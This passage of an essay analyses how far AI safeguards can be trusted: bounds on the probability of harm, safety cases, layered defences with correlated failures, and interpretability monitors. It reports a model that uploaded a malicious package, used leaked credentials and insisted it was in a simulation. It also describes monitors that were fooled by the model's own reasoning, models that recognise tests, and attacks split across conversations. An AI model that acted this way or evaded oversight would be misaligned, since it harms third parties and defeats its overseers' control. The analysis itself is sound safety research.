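P(*i*) ≥ α × (total probability of *i* and all theories ranked above it)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the probability that the true theory had at the start, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

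true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

Suppose an AI at a chemical plant proposes to open a valve, and four theories of the plant remain.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 9% | 20% |
| D | 1% | 90% |

The average prediction, weighted by probability, is a 3.1% chance of harm. With α at 0.05, the method drops only theory D and gives a limit of 20%. But if the true theory started with a probability of 10%, a guarantee that holds with 95% probability needs α below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The method then keeps theory D, the limit rises to 90%, and the AI has to leave the valve shut.

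A simpler version applies when the observations are independent draws from an unchanging source. It uses the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, which is C in this example. Once there is enough data, this theory's prediction is at least as high as the true risk, but the theorem doesn't specify how much is enough. The weaker verifiers in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* have the same limitation.

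The guarantee depends on the true theory being on the list from the start, an assumption that can also fail in an assistance game. Choosing α also requires a lower limit on the true theory's starting probability. If a million theories start out equally probable, α has to be below 0.00000005 for 95% reliability, so the method has to consider extremely improbable theories, one of which will often predict disaster.

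The data on harm can also be wrong. The theories "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" predict the same observations as long as the records are correct. If an AI tampers with the records, the data will favour the wrong theory. A small enough α very probably keeps both theories under consideration until the first tampering. The system could then block tampering in advance if the true theory counts it as harm.

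Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a small simulated game. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps and learned from the rewards which features raised them, considering 1,024 possible theories. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that killed the agent, so seeking high rewards was dangerous. When α was close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but got little reward. When α was close to 1, the safeguard rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the safeguard performed about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, though it sometimes led to more deaths and less reward. The experiment shows that the method can be run, but doesn't establish that its caution justifies the lost reward.

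### Scientist AI

Bengio has since made this kind of caution part of a larger proposal called Scientist AI, which he and his colleagues set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system would explain the world and answer questions but would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Scientist AI could help with research or act as a safeguard by estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate was too high.

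This would use a system with no reason to deceive people to supervise one that might. But nobody can list and weigh every theory of the world, so a real version would have to approximate the probabilities with a neural network, and the bound would become an estimate. Bengio and colleagues identified this problem in 2024 and asked how to ensure that the agent had not learned to exploit loopholes in the estimator, as Goodhart's law would predict. The approach also assumes that the supervising system stays free of goals, but people could turn it into an agent, as Hatfield-Dodds warned about AI tools.

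### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that connects a developer's evidence, usually of several kinds, to a decision. Its main claim might be that a model has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of stealing its own weights during one year of use inside a company. Narrower claims support the main one, and evidence supports each narrower claim. British offshore oil operators have had to write safety cases since the inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people.

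*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make that an AI is safe: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from inability is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops working as AI becomes more capable.

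Published examples are mostly sketches and templates. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) considers an AI agent that works inside a company and might try to leak secret data. A red team, which plays the attacker, trains a version of the agent to try this while safeguards are running. The argument depends on three claims: that the red team got the agent to show its full ability, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use, and that the developer extrapolated cautiously from the tests. The tests are mainly evidence about the first claim, and the other two could be false if conditions in real use differ from those in the tests (distribution shift).

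In 2025, Anthropic published a report on whether its deployed models might sabotage people's work or oversight. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. That conclusion fairly reflects the evidence, but nobody could check it against a numerical limit.

One criticism of safety cases is that their writers set out to show that the system is safe, and may overlook evidence that it isn't. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the danger had been missed in the aircraft's safety case, partly because the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

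Another is that a very small number can be less certain than it looks. Suppose a safety case puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious error, and in that case the risk is one in 100. The overall risk is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or one in 10,000, about 100 times the stated figure. Improving the calculation won't help much unless people also become more confident in the argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) made this point in *Probing the Improbable*, about arguments that a particle collider could not destroy the Earth.

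### What regulators could require

Aviation and nuclear power are the usual models for numerical limits. US guidance for airliners puts the acceptable rate of a catastrophic system failure at about one per billion flight hours. The US nuclear regulator aims to keep serious damage to a reactor's core to less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

Engineers calculate such figures from the aircraft's design and the measured failure rates of its parts. Testing whole aircraft instead would take three billion flight hours, or about 340,000 years, even if nothing failed. Engineers don't do this calculation for software, because it doesn't wear out like a part. DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, assigns no failure rate and instead sets stricter requirements for development and testing where a failure would do more harm. A trained neural network is much more like software than like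 a physical part, so even aviation has no ready method for estimating how often one will fail.

The physicist Max Tegmark argues that governments should require AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of their systems, and to show that it is below a set limit before release. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist who considered the odds that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists then had well-tested equations for the reaction they feared, but no comparable theory predicts what a superhuman AI will do. The rule would stop developers from releasing a system if they can't produce a credible number. Tegmark intends this effect, so that developers bear the consequences of not knowing the risk.

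In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), instead proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He writes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that the right choices can make them "very small". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from earlier that year, says that companies' transparency about their safety practices is no longer enough.

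According to Quartz (2026), that framework would require independent safety tests and let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks. It would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, made by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These thresholds determine who has to take the tests but do not set an acceptable level of risk.

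In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports independent audits of risk assessments but asks who would do them and judge whether a report was good enough. He doubts that a law could specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game, and notes that the major companies already test their models before release. A numerical limit would make it clearer when a company had failed, but it could reward the companies that made the most optimistic assumptions. Auditors would therefore need to be able to reject the assumptions as well as check the arithmetic.

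## Combining several imperfect safeguards

Tests can seldom show that any one safeguard has a very low failure rate, so developers use several, in the hope that one will work when another fails. Engineers call this defence in depth. A nuclear power station, for example, has equipment designed to run reliably, instruments that detect problems, and emergency plans in case both fail. The psychologist James Reason compared such a system to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a safeguard, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident happens when holes in every slice line up.

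### Ten layers and one shared weakness

Suppose an AI system has ten safeguards, each of which misses 10% of dangerous cases, and any one of them is enough to prevent harm. If they fail independently, all ten fail in 0.1<sup>10</sup> of cases, or one in ten billion. Dung and Mai (2025) use this example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* to show why a stack of weak safeguards can be much safer than a single strong one. They also consider the opposite extreme, where all ten always fail in the same cases. The joint failure rate is then 10%, so nine of the ten safeguards add nothing.

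Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. A common-cause failure is one condition that defeats several safeguards at once. If 1% of cases defeat every layer, the joint rate is about 1%, which is a hundred million times worse than one in ten billion. Write *c* for the share of such cases and *q* for each layer's failure rate in all other cases. Then

P(all *n* layers fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*<sup>*n*</sup>

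The table sets *c* at 1% and *q* at 9.1%, so that each layer still fails in 10% of cases overall.

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.00% |

With the common cause, the last seven layers together lower the overall failure rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Halving the share of cases that defeat every layer would lower it far more. Developers who test each layer separately can't tell which column describes their system, because every layer fails 10% of the time in both.

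The value of a new layer depends on how many of the attacks that get past the other layers it catches. Suppose the existing safeguards let through 1% of attacks. Filter A catches 95% of all attacks but only 5% of the ones that now get through. Filter B catches half of all attacks, including half of the ones that now get through. Adding A lowers the share of attacks that get through to 0.95%, while adding B lowers it to 0.5%. For this reason, Dung and Mai think researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the others to a more reliable one that fails when they do.

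### Separately written programs that failed together

Some engineers once hoped to make software very reliable by having several people write the same program and taking a majority vote of the results. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the underlying assumption, that the programs would fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities, working separately, each wrote a program from the same specification. The programs read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs.

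The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

Voting still helped. The published counts imply that a majority vote among three programs picked at random would fail about 37 times in a million, a rate 19 times lower than the average single program's. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed about once in a million. The experiment is therefore evidence against estimating a combined failure rate by multiplying the individual rates, but not against redundancy.

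In a 1990 analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found that some of the programmers had made equivalent mistakes. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs, because certain special cases were hard to handle in several parts of the program. Having different people write the programs doesn't prevent this. Suppose every layer fails on 1% of easy cases and 19% of hard ones, and half of all cases are hard. Each layer then fails 10% of the time on average. Even if nothing else links the layers, ten of them fail together about 300 times as often as they would if their failures were fully independent.

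The factor of ten may not apply elsewhere, because the programmers were students and the experiment covered only one program. It may also be too low for some systems. All 27 students worked from the same specification, so a mistake in it would have affected every program without showing up when the programs were compared.

### Language models that make the same mistake

A cheap way to add a safeguard to an AI system is to have another language model check its work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined whether different models err on different questions, using over 350 models, two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so its main measure counts only the questions that both get wrong. On one leaderboard, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to 60% of those questions. Two models choosing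 at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time.

Models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even when different companies had built them. Part of this may be harmless, because some wrong answers are nearly right and better models may tend to choose those. But replacing a weak checker with a stronger one may also make the checker's errors more like those of the model it checks.

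Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They also found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A judge can therefore reward an error it shares with the model it is judging, as well as fail to notice it.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the effect in a larger group of models answering legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because nobody can identify the best model without knowing the answers. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right more than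 99% of the time.

Any one safeguard can usually block an action, so a dangerous action gets through only if all of them miss it. The relevant figure from the legal test is therefore the share of questions that all 15 models got wrong, which was 1.6%. If each model had erred independently 20% of the time, that share would have been about one in 30 billion. Answering legal questions is different from spotting dangerous behaviour, but these are the only kinds of numbers available for many models at once, and they resemble those in the right-hand column of the first table.

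When every layer can veto a request, false alarms also accumulate. If ten layers each wrongly block 5% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they block about 40%. Independence helps the layers catch danger, but it also means they block more harmless requests. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) adds that many of the checks in such stacks are themselves trained models that make mistakes, and that heavy layering slows the system down. A developer under pressure to keep customers may respond by loosening every layer at once.

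### Seven techniques against seven failure modes

Dung and Mai ask which alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. They compare seven techniques, three of which fit easily into the way developers train models now: reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor.

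The other four are less standard. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. Scientist AI is Bengio's proposal for an AI system without goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AIs to solve, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined results.

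A failure mode is a condition in which a technique has a real chance of failing. In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique prone to failing in that condition.

| Technique | High safety tax | Extreme or sudden capability growth | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Checking is no easier than doing | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
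| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

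The top three rows are almost identical because all three techniques adjust a pretrained model with feedback. They therefore depend on someone being able to judge the model's outputs and on the trained behavior generalizing to new situations. A model that behaves well only during training could defeat all three, so a developer who uses them together has fewer than three independent safeguards.

Scientist AI and iterated amplification have different weaknesses, but both have a high safety tax. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and amplification needs a person to divide up every task. Private companies that fear falling behind are unlikely to adopt either, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might.

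Dung and Mai call their conceptual analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. They ran no experiments, and the table doesn't show how likely any failure is. Two techniques with a "yes" in the same column might still fail in different cases. If early deception gave each an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 1%.

Some entries also conflict with the paper's text. According to the table, iterated amplification is not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. Counting both would give it four failure modes instead of two and weaken the case for it. The text lists capability growth as a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table marks it "unclear". In their discussion, Dung and Mai describe deception as the only weakness of representation engineering, although the table and their earlier analysis include bad generalisation.

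This last conflict affects one of their main recommendations, to combine debate with representation engineering because the two fail in different conditions. According to the table, both methods can still fail through bad generalisation. Also, nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model. The table's entries for the three cheap techniques match the text, so the finding that these techniques share most of their weaknesses doesn't depend on the disputed entries.

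Some safety techniques cannot be combined. Debate and amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process, but today's models acquire most of their abilities before they are trained to behave well. Dung and Mai therefore see some value in keeping techniques in reserve. For example, if resistance to shutdown became a serious problem, developers could switch to training the kind of agents Thornley proposes, which have no preference about when they are shut down.

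### What deployed layers achieve

Dung and Mai left out monitors and other outside controls, which they consider promising additions because such controls work so differently from training. A typical product already combines a safety-trained model with filters on user messages and model replies, and with monitors that look for misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

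Results against determined attackers are worse. According to developers' own figures for models released between May 2024 and August 2025, attacks that hide instructions in material a model reads have become less successful, but an attacker who could try ten times still succeeded at a relatively high rate. One public contest collected over 60,000 successful attacks of various kinds on leading models. Repeated attempts matter because an attacker may need only one to succeed. If 1% of attempts get through every layer, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

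Some attacks exploit an assumption that several layers share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of someone who asks in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch, and in another which wires to connect. The model, the input filter and the output filter may each judge one conversation at a time, and each conversation looks innocent. Adding another filter of the same kind wouldn't help, but a monitor that follows an account across conversations might. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a similar problem within one conversation, which gradually becomes harmful although every reply looks acceptable.

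Releasing a model's weights can remove several safeguards at once, because people can then run the model without the developer's filters and monitors, and can also modify it to stop refusing requests. The developer can't recall the weights after release.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds little evidence on how well safeguards work across the many ways people use AI in practice, partly because developers differ widely in how much they disclose. It doesn't give a joint failure rate for any complete stack of safeguards. Outsiders would find one hard to estimate because they would need to know which attacks got past each layer, not just how many.

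### One false assumption behind several safeguards

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic had reported three of them in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and found the fourth in August. In each test, Claude had to break into a machine belonging to a fictional organisation and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave it access.

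The test's isolation was meant to keep any attack away from real systems, and two other safeguards depended on it. Isolation made it seem safe to switch off the filters that normally stop Claude from helping with hacking, which is standard practice in such tests. Claude was also less likely to hold back if it thought its targets were imaginary, and its instructions didn't list which systems it could attack. One wrong setting therefore weakened all three safeguards at once.

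In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account at PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that Claude used to get into a security company's database. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that were checking new packages.

Claude wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic accepted this as the explanation. Later experiments cast doubt on that explanation. Separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at each piece of evidence on its own and judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment before it committed to the upload and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The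 model then acknowledged that the internet might be real in 88% of replays, compared with about 11% before, but went ahead with the upload about as often. Only an unambiguous statement that a system was live stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

The false assumption doesn't fully explain the four incidents. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented them all, but also concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access, so nobody was mistaken about the connection. The faulty setting would have mattered much less if there had also been a sound layer of alignment.

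Anthropic then checked which of its other safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The hacking filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and the system that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. Although the monitor was a separate system, it relied on an account written by the model it was checking.

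These checks took place after the researchers knew what to look for, so they are weaker evidence about the next incident. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. At that rate, the newer models' own behaviour would still be a poor final safeguard.

### Looking inside the model

If what a model writes can mislead monitors, another layer could examine the activity inside its network. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now works mainly on uses like this, after years of trying to understand neural networks completely. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post.

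As models do more of their reasoning internally, their written reasoning becomes less informative, and every monitor that reads it becomes weaker at the same time, however many monitors a developer has. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

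A tool that reads a model's internal activity uses different evidence from a text monitor, so it could catch some of the cases that text monitors miss. Anthropic used two such tools to study the Mythos 5 incident. One turns a network's internal activity into a paragraph of ordinary language, but the paragraph sometimes includes fabricated details. The other scores how closely the activity matches what normally comes before a given word. Anthropic treats a result as meaningful when both tools point to the same idea. The results weakly suggested that the model's claims were sometimes more confident than its internal state. The text monitor could not have detected this discrepancy, but the evidence was too weak to justify stopping the model.

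Lindsey's team says that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An unreliable layer can still be useful if its mistakes are unrelated to the other layers' mistakes, as with filter B in the earlier example. No published figures show how far this is true of interpretability tools. The advantage could also disappear if a developer trains a model on a monitor's scores, since this may teach the model to avoid detection instead of behaving better.

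The same reasoning applies to gathering evidence about a model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes combining fixed tests, observation of real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. A model that recognises tests could distort the results of both the fixed tests and the attempts to provoke it. Observing real use avoids that problem but may miss rare failures. OpenAI was surprised to find that models which often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still informative.

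### Whether all safeguards pass through the same bottlenecks

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that layering safeguards can't make AI safe enough, because every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as the people who write the code, the regulators who make the rules, or the physical devices that cut the power. Each of these can realistically become only so reliable, while the damage a failure could do may keep growing as AI becomes more powerful.

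They go further and argue that safeguards could make things worse. Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. The argument for AI has three main premises:

- A serious failure will happen sooner or later.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result.
- Safeguards delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.

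If the damage from a failure doubles every year, for instance, delaying the failure by five years makes the damage 32 times greater. Cappelen and colleagues count an event as a failure only if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. They present the argument as a puzzle about which premise to reject, though they think the obvious replies don't defeat it.

One reply is that failure isn't certain if safeguards keep improving. If the chance of disaster is 1% in the first year and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. Cappelen and colleagues answer that each improvement is harder than the last, as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the board. They add that causing damage requires no such precision. Their answer makes a steady halving look optimistic, but it doesn't show that disaster is certain.

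The bottleneck argument also requires every safeguard to depend on the same person, company or machine. Otherwise, there is no fixed limit on how reliable the combination can be. Two inspectors who each miss one fault in 100 will together miss about one in 10,000 if they work separately and the faults are equally easy to spot. Dung and Mai accept that every technique depends on fallible people and devices, and they see this as a reason to use several.

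The company that trains a model usually also runs the filters, writes the tests and decides when to switch any of these safeguards off, so a single bad decision can affect all of them. Some protections are outside the developer's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists screening of DNA orders, stocks of medicines, and offline backups for rebuilding systems after an attack. These would limit the damage even if every safeguard inside an AI company had failed, though the report finds little evidence so far on how well they would work against AI-related harm.

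Measures like these also weaken the second premise, because a later failure need not be worse if society is better prepared for it. Cappelen and colleagues partly accept this. They say fixing handles to the cliff could be a good idea, since handles make a fall less likely and let the climber slow herself if she does fall. But they doubt that such measures could keep up with very powerful AI.

Their argument is strongest when safeguards make developers confident enough to build more powerful systems sooner, or hide small failures that would have served as a warning. When one layer fails and the next catches the problem, developers can get that warning without a disaster, but only if someone records and investigates the failure. If an outer filter silently blocks a model's attempts to break into other systems, the product seems safe, and developers don't find out that only one layer is still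 working.
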